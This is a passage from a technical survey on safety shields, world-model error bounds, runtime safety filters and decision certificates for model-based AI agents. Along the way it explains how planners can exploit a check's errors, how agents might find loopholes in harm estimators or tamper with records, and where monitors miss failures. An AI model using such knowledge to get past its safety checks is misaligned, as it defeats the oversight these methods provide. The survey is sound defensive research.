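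When a specification allows some risk of an accident, no shield can guarantee that limit and also leave every acceptable agent alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that always causes an accident, and the specification allows accidents at most half the time. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one room meets the specification, but one that takes it in both always has an accident. A shield that observes the agent in the left room can't determine what it would have done in the right one. To guarantee the limit, the shield must therefore block the dangerous action in at least one room, which interferes with an acceptable agent that takes it only there.

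One solution is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible. The shield allows an action only if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's share. With a total permitted risk of 1% over 100 steps, each share could be 0.01%. If the true transition probabilities are unknown, the shield can estimate the risk with a learned model. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this by sampling rollouts, and switches to a backup policy when too many of them end in a violation.

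A planner can apply the same kind of check to whole plans, discarding those whose predicted risk is too high and choosing the best of the rest. Searching over many plans can then select for the check's errors. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, half of them unsafe but faster than any safe plan, and the check wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000. About five unsafe plans pass, and the planner picks one of them because they are the fastest. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe plan passes is over 99%.

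### When the model is only approximate

A guarantee can survive some error in the model. Let $d$ be the largest probability that a plan fails according to the model, $H$ the number of steps, and $e$, as in the earlier bound on predicted reward, the largest total variation distance between the model and reality at any step. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure})\;\le\;d+H\,e$$

This is because the plan fails with probability at most $d$ when it runs entirely inside the model, and each step moved from the model into reality raises that probability by at most $e$. After all $H$ steps have been moved, the entire plan runs in reality and fails with probability at most $d + He$. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same relation in reverse. To keep the total error below some limit, they require the error at each step to be below that limit divided by $H$.

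With $d=0.001$, $e=0.001$ and $H=100$, the bound is 0.001 + 0.1 = 10.1%, and nearly all of it comes from model error. A perfect verifier that proved the plan could never fail in the model would only lower the bound to 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a policy that is provably safe in a model with at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps, which here is 90.5%. (The bound on predicted reward grows with the square of the horizon, but this one grows only in proportion to it, because a plan needs to fail only once.)

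An error of 0.001 is already very small for a learned model. Among Li and colleagues' fine-tuned simulators, only the one for household tasks came close to it. To lower the bound to 1% for the 100-step plan, $e$ would have to be at most 0.00009. Even if every action had only one correct result, engineers would need about 33,000 test predictions with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the average error rate is that low.

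Those tests would also have to come from states the plan really reaches, because each step into reality in the argument above starts from such a state, and $e$ has to hold there. A low average error on test data doesn't ensure that. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. The survey adds that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

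Rechecking the plan every five steps by itself leaves the bound at 10%, because each of the 20 checks allows for 5 × 0.001 of model error. Frequent checks help if the agent can detect when events depart from the predictions and switch to something safer in time. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that a cautious backup controller could still recover after the next couple of steps. That is much easier to prove than safety over the whole task, although the backup's ability to recover is also an assumption about the world.

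### Guarding against every plausible model

Engineers can use a range of models that fit the data instead of a single one. If a robot has crossed a wet floor 300 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the risk of slipping is zero, but a true risk of up to about 1% is consistent with the record at 95% confidence. A shield that blocks actions with a risk above 0.5% would allow the crossing if it used the simplest estimate. If it used the upper end of the range, it would block the crossing until the record reached about 600 crossings without a slip.

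*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from sets of transition probabilities learned from data. Each safety-relevant state and action has its own set, which contains the true probabilities with high confidence. The shield allows only behaviour that stays within the risk limit under the worst probabilities in the sets. In the paper's experiments, these shields kept agents safe and permitted higher rewards as the data grew, while shields built on single estimates could violate the limit. The method requires samples for every relevant state and action, which is realistic for a small list of states but not for every possible web page or camera image, unless engineers can group them into a few categories that preserve what matters for safety.

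Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, extend the idea to complete theories of the world. Their predictor gives each theory a probability and updates it as data arrives. Averaging the theories' forecasts could hide a serious warning from a minority of them, so the check uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I^{\alpha}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

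Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $I^\alpha$ is the set of plausible ones. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 0.1%, 1% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average forecast is 4.4%. With $\alpha=0.05$, all three theories count as plausible and the bound is 40%. With $\alpha=0.2$, the least likely theory drops out and the bound is only 1%, even though the risk is 40% if that theory is true.

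The inequality holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's prior probability. This assumes only that the true model is on the list, which is weaker than assuming that one particular model is true. But if the list is long, the true model's prior probability is small, so $\alpha$ has to be very small.

Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a game with ten slot machines that explode if they pay out too much. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with $\delta=5\%$ needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, as this guarantee requires, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With intermediate values, the agent did about as well as with a check that averaged the theories. With large values, the check usually underestimated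 the risk of dangerous actions.

A pretrained network doesn't contain an explicit list of theories with probabilities, so engineers would have to train another network to estimate those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list errors in that estimate as an open problem, along with the possibility that the agent learns to find loopholes in it. Until the recording system fails, the data also can't distinguish the theory that harm has occurred from the theory that someone has recorded harm. A sufficiently cautious check keeps both theories, so it can reject a first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

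### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if researchers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
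| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A language or video model that predicts the next state directly is at level 1. A language model that writes a simulator as a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check the program. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with measurable error that can be analyzed formally. The measured error would supply the missing value of $e$.

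Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead of a single forecast. For example, a robot in a corridor could assume that a person may move in any direction at up to two metres a second, without predicting where the person wants to go. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it must stay at least one metre plus its own stopping distance away from the person.

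### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics mainly doubt that this approach works outside software and simple machines. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating years of activity in trillions of cells. Researchers would also have to measure the body's starting state, and Google's map of a millionth of a human brain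 took years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body. Ammann's broader reply is that a model can be true without being exact. Predicting that a machine will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove it safe, even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. Ammann also recommends monitoring the agent as it runs and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model.

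This reply works for the robot in the corridor, because a person's top speed limits where they can be, but it is harder to apply to persuasion. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct such a safe overestimate of human psychology. If the set of possible reactions to a report includes every way a manager could misunderstand it, even an honest report would fail the check. Narrowing the set would require a reliable theory of how people form beliefs.

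Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects more generally that someone must still show that the world model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent analysing the specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone who has to audit the assumptions, though they could still be false.

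They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's knowledge may be spread through a neural network in a form that no verifier can use. The system also needs to predict only what will happen under the plan it intends to follow, while a safety guarantee must cover every harmful outcome of every plan the verifier approves.

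The main public programme built on these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out to show that AI could work behind a verified "gatekeeper" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, the area where critics and supporters disagree least.

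In May 2026, the new director set out a revised plan in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The director now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the plan starts with cybersecurity, leaving applications such as energy and medical devices for later. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Software is a favourable place to start because its code largely determines what it does, so a model of it can be nearly exact. Success with software would still leave open whether the approach can work for a hospital or a negotiation.

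### A guarantee that bypasses the learned model

Engineers can also design a controller whose safety guarantee does not depend on the large model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's controller into two networks. A large pretrained model interprets the instruction and any camera images, and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner (lidar), and chooses the action.

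The small network is simple enough to verify. A program searches for regions of the input space where the network always satisfies rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. The search covers every value the large model could send, so a hallucination can't invalidate the result. In the remaining regions, a shield checks each action as the robot moves and replaces unsafe ones.

For a wheeled robot in a real room, verification covered 77.1% of the possible inputs. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and reached its goal 61.1% of the time in both cases. Eighteen collision-free episodes are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, so the safety claim depends heavily on the proof. In simulation, the shield eliminated violations in all the environments, but one version's success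 rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

The proof also leaves room for some unsafe inputs. For the real robot, the verifier's target was 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region would be unsafe. This is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's time, so a robot that often encounters the unsafe inputs would break the rules more often than the figure suggests. As with $e$, the risk depends on which states the agent visits.

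The guarantee also assumes that the sensors are calibrated and detect whatever the robot could hit. In the simulated indoor task, the lidar had 11 rays across the half-circle in front of the robot. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so they could miss a table leg. Glass can also be hard for lidar to detect. The rules also contain a small world model, since a safe distance depends on how far the robot moves in one step (about six centimetres in the simulation) and on whether obstacles can move towards it. Engineers can measure these quantities far more easily than a video model's accuracy.

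Corsi and colleagues' rules cover only hazards that these sensors can measure. A lidar reading doesn't show that an object is a glass cup or that it shouldn't stand near the edge of a table. To keep the cup from falling, the robot would have to recognise it and predict the fall, which again requires a learned model that nobody has verified.

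## Certifying decisions and filtering actions with an imperfect model

A planner can choose correctly between two options, such as walking and taking the bus, if its world model's errors are smaller than the real difference between them. Some researchers therefore make claims about a single decision or action rather than guarantee full safety. CURE estimates how much a planner could lose by relying on its model. Dual-Frontier lets an agent depart from its usual action only when the predicted gain exceeds the model's likely error. Latent safety filters check each action just before a robot carries it out.

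### How CURE bounds the loss

Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one chosen. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* limits regret for planners that generate a video of each action's result and score it. Its certificate rests on a bound from Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. The bound combines two quantities:

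- **Support.** The weight $\alpha_\pi(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_b(a\mid x)$ compares how often the planner $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ take action $a$ in scene $x$. A large weight means the planner relies on an action that the recordings rarely contain.
- **Model error.** $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the predicted value $\hat u(x,a)$ on the training data. It leaves out any error that all the actions in a scene share, since that doesn't affect the choice.

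The planner's average regret then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\alpha_{\pi^*}-\alpha_\pi\|+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*)-\hat u_\pi(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ always takes the best action $a^*$, $\hat u_\pi$ is the predicted value of the planner's own choice, and the double bars mean the root mean square over the training data. The inequality holds because the regret is the difference the model predicts plus the error in that prediction. The predicted difference is the right-hand term, which is never positive for a planner that always picks the highest prediction. The error is the average of the model's error times the difference in weights, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't exceed the product of their root mean squares.

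Nobody can compute this bound directly, because it requires knowing the best action. CURE therefore compares the planner with a policy that takes the same action $b$ in every scene:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b=G_b-\hat\varepsilon\,D_b$$

Here $G_b$ is the average gain over $b$ that the model predicts for the planner, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model error estimated from held-out recordings. $D_b$ is the root mean square difference between the planner's weights and the weights for always taking $b$. The model passes if $\mathrm{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is the largest loss engineers will tolerate.

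Suppose a robot can push a block in a usual or an unusual way, and the planner always picks the unusual one. The model predicts that the unusual push gains 0.3 over the usual one, its typical error is 0.05, and $\tau$ is zero. If the unusual push makes up a share $p$ of the recordings, the difference in weights is $\sqrt{1/p+1/(1-p)}$.

| Share of recordings with the unusual push | Allowance for error | Certificate | Decision |
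|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.18 | Accept |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.07 | Accept |
| 0.5% | 0.71 | −0.41 | Reject |

The prediction is the same in all three rows. CURE rejects the last one because, even with a typical error of 0.05, the error could be 0.7 on a push that appears in one recording in 200.

A planner can do better than every fixed action and still make many mistakes. If a robot should push left in half the scenes and right in the others, a planner that chooses correctly in two-thirds of them beats both "always left" and "always right", but it is wrong in the other third. A version for single decisions is more useful because it compares the planner's choice with each alternative in the scene at hand. But it skips alternatives that the data barely covers, and its single error estimate for all scenes may be too low for an unusual one.

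### Repairing a model that fails

CURE stands for Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore. In practice the steps run in a different order:

1. **Certify.** Test three versions of the world model. One has ordinary training, another gives rare actions extra weight, and the last also trains on the actions the planner prefers.
2. **Explore.** If no version passes, carry out the actions that lack data, record the results and retrain.
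3. **Upweight.** If several versions pass, keep the one with the largest margin.
4. **Rollout.** If the leading actions are too close to separate, generate more videos of each and consider more candidates. If one of the close contenders lacks data, go back to exploring.

CURE divides the new recordings among the actions according to each one's shortfall. With ten possible actions and a maximum weight of 10, each action needs 1% of the recordings. In a set of 10,000 recordings, an action with 20 is 80 short.

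The experiments covered simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and pushing blocks on a table in simulation and on real video. Regret is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. In simulated pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Part of this gap comes from pooling models trained on good and poor data, since the certificate passed 37% of decisions where support was high and only 4% where it was low. Within a single model, the certificate's correlation with regret was still −0.40.

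Video quality did not predict which decisions were good. Within a single model, a standard measure of how closely a video matches the real one had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03). If a planner had trusted the best 22% of videos by that measure, the trusted decisions would have had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others. The model with ordinary training also produced more realistic videos than the one CURE selected, but had about three times the regret.

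The next table gives average regret on four sets of tasks, depending on how many recordings departed from a default action.

| Method | 0.5% of recordings | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World action model | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary world model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| The same with more rollouts | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| The same with 300 new recordings | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Cautious scoring with ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
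| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Most of the gain at the lowest level of support came from new recordings. In simulated pushing, adding 300 recordings cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29 when CURE chose the actions, to 0.31 when the researchers spread the recordings evenly over the actions, and to 0.38 when the recordings came from the original behaviour policy. Considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 didn't help there, because the model was wrong about the additional candidates too.

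The main tests used a 28-million-parameter model, but the certificate also worked with CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator. Decisions that passed had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the others. All these tests involved choosing one action for a whole video, which is simpler than replanning at every step.

A more basic limit is that CURE estimates the model's error from recordings made under the same behaviour policy. In the refund example, where people asked mainly when they had a valid claim, the model would match those recordings almost perfectly, so CURE could certify a plan that loses money. Regret also measures lost value rather than danger, so if every available action is harmful, the least harmful one has no regret.

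### Why failures don't show what went wrong

When a plan fails, engineers need to know whether to improve the world model or the planner. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a log of failures may not contain the answer. Suppose three routes lead to the station, and the model predicts that all of them miss the train. The planner compares only routes A and B, and takes A if they tie. In reality, A always misses the train and C always catches it, but nobody has tried B.

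If B always catches the train, the model is at fault, because the planner would have chosen B if the prediction had been correct. If B always misses it, the planner is at fault, because it would never have considered C. The log is the same in both cases because it contains only failed trips on A, which the model predicted correctly. If B works 70% of the time and catching the train is worth 10 points, the model accounts for 7 points of the loss and the planner for 3.

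A method that uses only the log cannot guarantee that its division of the loss is off by less than half the total, however long the log is. Trying B provides the missing information. In 400 pairs of small simulated worlds, targeted trials raised the share of correct attributions from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%.

### Acting only on a large enough advantage

Dual-Frontier doesn't try to decide whether the model is good in general. It compares a proposed action with a reference action, such as whatever the agent would do without the model, and computes

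$$T=S-B-\xi$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage of the proposal, $B$ is a bound on the model's error about that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of rollouts. The agent takes the proposed action only if $T$ is positive. If the proposal looks good but doesn't pass, the system collects evidence about it while the agent keeps to the reference action.

Suppose the reference is to walk to the station, worth 8 points, and 200 rollouts of a new tram route average 9.4, a predicted advantage of 1.4. The model's error on similar past comparisons was nearly always below 0.9, and the sampling error is about 0.3. Then $T=1.4-0.9-0.3=0.2$, so the agent takes the tram. With only 50 rollouts, the sampling error would double to 0.6 and $T$ would be −0.1, so the agent would reject the tram, though more rollouts could reverse that. If the model's error could be as large as 1.5, it would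 exceed the predicted advantage. No number of rollouts would make the tram pass, so someone would have to try the route.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the bounds hold in every state, an agent that applies this rule at each step never does worse on average than the reference policy. But worst-case bounds make the rule very hard to satisfy. In the earlier ten-step example, the simulation lemma bounded the error at 0.9 points. Since the estimate for each option could be off by that much, $B$ would be 1.8 out of a possible 10 points. Over 30 steps it would be 17.4 out of 30, and hardly any proposal would pass.

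A more practical version sets $B$ by conformal prediction, using past comparisons whose true results are known. It limits the probability that a proposal brings no improvement and the agent accepts it. This probability is measured over all proposals, not just the accepted ones, so if the limit is 5% and the agent accepts 10% of proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could bring no improvement.

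In small simulated worlds with 16 states, the rule cut the share of harmful uses of the model from 5.1% to 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on three sets of tasks that require calling software tools. A small language model wrote a tool call, and then Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its effect. They used a fifth of the requests to calibrate the error bound. The table shows average success on the rest.

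| Rule for accepting revisions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no world model) | 63% | 74% |
| Always | 51% | 51% |
| When repeated predictions agree | 80% | 81% |
| When the predicted advantage is positive | 85% | 86% |
| Dual-Frontier | 92% | 92% |

Always trusting the world model gave worse results than ignoring it. Most of the reported gain came from rejecting revisions with no predicted advantage, and the two allowances for error added six or seven points.

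These results need an explanation before anyone relies on them, because some don't fit the described set-up, in which every rule chose between the same original call and the same revision. On one set of tasks, a rule based on the model's confidence accepted 99.5% of the revisions for Llama, so its success rate could differ from that of always accepting by at most half a percentage point, but the reported rates are 35.1% and 22.5%, respectively. On the same tasks, Dual-Frontier accepted 55.6% of revisions, which would limit its success rate to 66.9%, but the reported figure is 78.1%. Its proofs and the results from the small simulated worlds are therefore stronger evidence for Dual-Frontier than the 92%.

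### Filtering a robot's actions

CURE and Dual-Frontier compare the value of different actions, whereas a safety filter asks whether an action could lead to a failure the robot can't avoid. Nobody can easily write equations for spilling a bag of sweets, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works on the features of a learned world model. Researchers call these features the latent state, $z$. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns from labelled images to give a negative score when a failure is visible. The filter then learns a safety value

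$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means that, according to the model, the robot will fail whatever it does. This can be true before anything has gone wrong. If a robot pulls up too hard on the bottom of an open bag, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If that state's safety value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action with the highest safety value. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. But it learns safety values from rollouts of its own world model, so its assurance applies only to the world as the model represents it.

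The latent state may also leave out information that matters for safety. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same features, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and counts the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe cases share a cell in this way, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15% of safe actions to block every recorded danger. In a visual navigation task, features from a separate network trained only to recognise danger had less of this overlap than the world model's own features, and the filter using them refused fewer safe actions.

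### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained without examples of a car entering one of the forbidden zones. When the car drove into that zone in a rollout, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement within the ensemble as a failure that the filter must avoid. It sets the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on familiar cases. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

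Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give an example that UNISafe misses. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble members still agreed because none had seen the slippery area, and the car hit an obstacle.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running. After each step, ACoFi uses the new observation to check whether the safety value it gave the last action was too high. If so, it switches to the backup policy more readily. In a simulated driving task, ACoFi's most cautious setting reduced the number of unsafe steps out of 1,000 to 20, from 140 with a fixed threshold. But the unsafe steps were identified using the same learned safety value. With either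 filter, the car reached about one goal per run, compared with six without a filter. ACoFi also failed on Cao and Bansal's slippery area. Its safety value was learned from the same wrong model, so the old and new estimates agreed while the car was heading for the obstacle.

### Widening the margin after an error

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It then draws a ball around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value inside it:

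$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q_{t+1}}V(z)$$

The ball's radius $q_{t+1}$ grows when recent predictions have been wrong, so the filter intervenes earlier. It is small when they have been accurate, and the filter then rarely intervenes.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that changes over time. ACoFi uses it too. After each step, the method updates a number $\alpha_t$ that determines the radius:

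$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Both papers use $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the next ball larger, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20%.

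This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it is weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee because it concerns only the average over the sequence. With these settings, the miss rate after $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of the target, so it could still be 37% after 100 steps.

On the slippery area, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal also had a simulated robot arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the observations or changed the model's timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter failed more often than UNISafe but completed the most tasks.

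In 480 runs on a real arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin and counted how many failed attempts each filter rescued. When the robot jerked the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When the filters received old camera images, the best of the other methods rescued half as many as the new filter. Because the robot was replaying fixed actions, these tests don't show how UNISafe's tendency to stall would affect a robot that has to complete the task.

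Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot crashes. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps with such an error is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are tolerances that set a maximum size for the ball. On the real arm, both were 0.25. For ten seconds of movement, or 150 steps, the theorem therefore promises with 75% probability that errors exceed the radius on at most 56% of steps.

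Even a much stronger limit wouldn't bound the number of crashes. A large prediction error can be harmless if nothing is nearby, and a single miss can make the robot drop the tomato. The robot can also crash when every error stays within the radius, because the safety value may be wrong or the backup policy may fail. Cao and Bansal state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee.

### New conditions, rare disasters and first mistakes

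CURE and the calibrated version of Dual-Frontier assume that new errors will resemble past ones. If the floor becomes slippery overnight, yesterday's error bound may be too small, and neither method can detect this before the agent acts. Adaptive conformal inference's guarantee on the average miss rate still holds after such a change, but Cao and Bansal's theorem does not. After five early misses in a row, $\alpha_t$ falls to zero and the method requires an infinitely large ball. Cao and Bansal cap the ball's size to keep the filter usable. They set the cap from earlier runs, and the theorem assumes that the new run is similar to those. The filter can still help when the new run differs, as it did in the slippery area, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

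A certificate on average value can also miss rare disasters. If an action loses 1,000 points once in 100,000 times, it reduces the average value by only 0.01, well within the tolerance of a typical certificate. Mootz and colleagues offer a more suitable guarantee, which limits the share of dangerous actions that a filter accepts. But guaranteeing a miss rate of at most $\delta$ requires at least $1/\delta-1$ recorded examples of dangerous actions. To miss no more than one in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 examples, drawn from the same kinds of danger the robot will meet. They therefore can't calibrate the filter for a kind of accident that has never happened. The guarantee also depends on a backup policy that works.

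Methods that learn from errors offer the least protection against an irreversible first mistake. An adaptive filter widens its margin only after it has observed a wrong prediction. The car on the slippery area had several steps in which to turn, but a robot that has just let go of a glass has no time to correct its mistake. Cao and Bansal's filter partly addresses this by starting with the largest ball it allows, though the ball may be small when a sudden change occurs later in the run. Collecting missing data can also be dangerous, because CURE's exploration step and Dual-Frontier's verification both involve trying uncertain actions. For actions that can't be undone, those trials should be run in a simulator, though the reliability of the results depends on the simulator's accuracy.

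Engineers can also keep the learned model from approving forbidden actions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model only to rank actions, while a separate shield blocks any that break rules about the robot's shape, joints and stopping distance. The table shows results from 600 simulated episodes for each set-up.

| Set-up | Success | Collisions |
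|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% |
| World model ranks the actions | 59% | 9% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

The shield accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, and adding the world model to it mainly helped the robot finish its tasks. A wrong prediction can make the robot choose a worse action, but not one that the shield forbids. The shield can still miss hazards, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor doesn't detect or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

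## Which alignment methods for model-based agents carry over

A shield that blocks forbidden actions works the same way whichever model ranks the remaining ones. Most other alignment methods for model-based agents depend on more properties of the world model. For example, they may require its states to have a known meaning, or its predictions to stay the same when the agent's goal changes. A model trained to imitate text or video meets only some of these requirements.

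### Staying close to the data

Millidge wants to treat planners and amortised models separately because they fail in different ways. A planner with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. Its designers control it mainly through the reward, so alignment work concentrates on getting the reward right. An amortised model generalises from its dataset, and neural networks generalise poorly far from their data. If that data makes dangerous behaviour very unlikely, more training should make the model safer by bringing it closer to the data. In that case, the main risk is that the model generalises wrongly. Aligning an amortised model therefore depends on the choice of data as well as the reward.

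Millidge concludes that asking a language model for an alignment textbook from the year 2100 cannot solve alignment. The training data contains no such textbook, only present-day speculation about what it would include, and a better model imitates that speculation more faithfully. The model could give a correct answer only through a lucky error in generalisation, and such errors should become rarer as models improve.

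Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, tried a similar request. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading also named a research group, the output announced a full solution but only outlined what the report would cover. A related model often classified newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 as fake, even when it had classified the same text with an earlier date as real. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that such models assume an unusual present instead of forecasting the future. They suggest training on documents in date order or with reliable date labels, which might produce real forecasts of future text. However, a forecast textbook could still contain only what the model was able to work out.

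Critics accept Millidge's distinction but doubt that it offers much protection. Training may produce search inside the network, because solving some problems is the best way to match their answers. Millidge thinks powerful search would be hard to fit into a fixed number of layers, while critics reply that nobody knows what such networks can implement. Search can also run across generated tokens, since a model that reasons in text can read its earlier steps and reject them. Reinforcement learning further weakens Millidge's argument because it rewards answers that work, whether or not a person has given them before.

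For the agents discussed here, the most important reply is that engineers can add an explicit planner. How far the agent then departs from the data depends on where its candidate plans come from. Suppose it draws $n$ whole plans independently from a pretrained model $\pi_0$ and carries out the best. It can choose a plan $p$ only if $p$ is among the $n$, so

$$P(\text{choose }p)\;\le\;n\,\pi_0(p)$$

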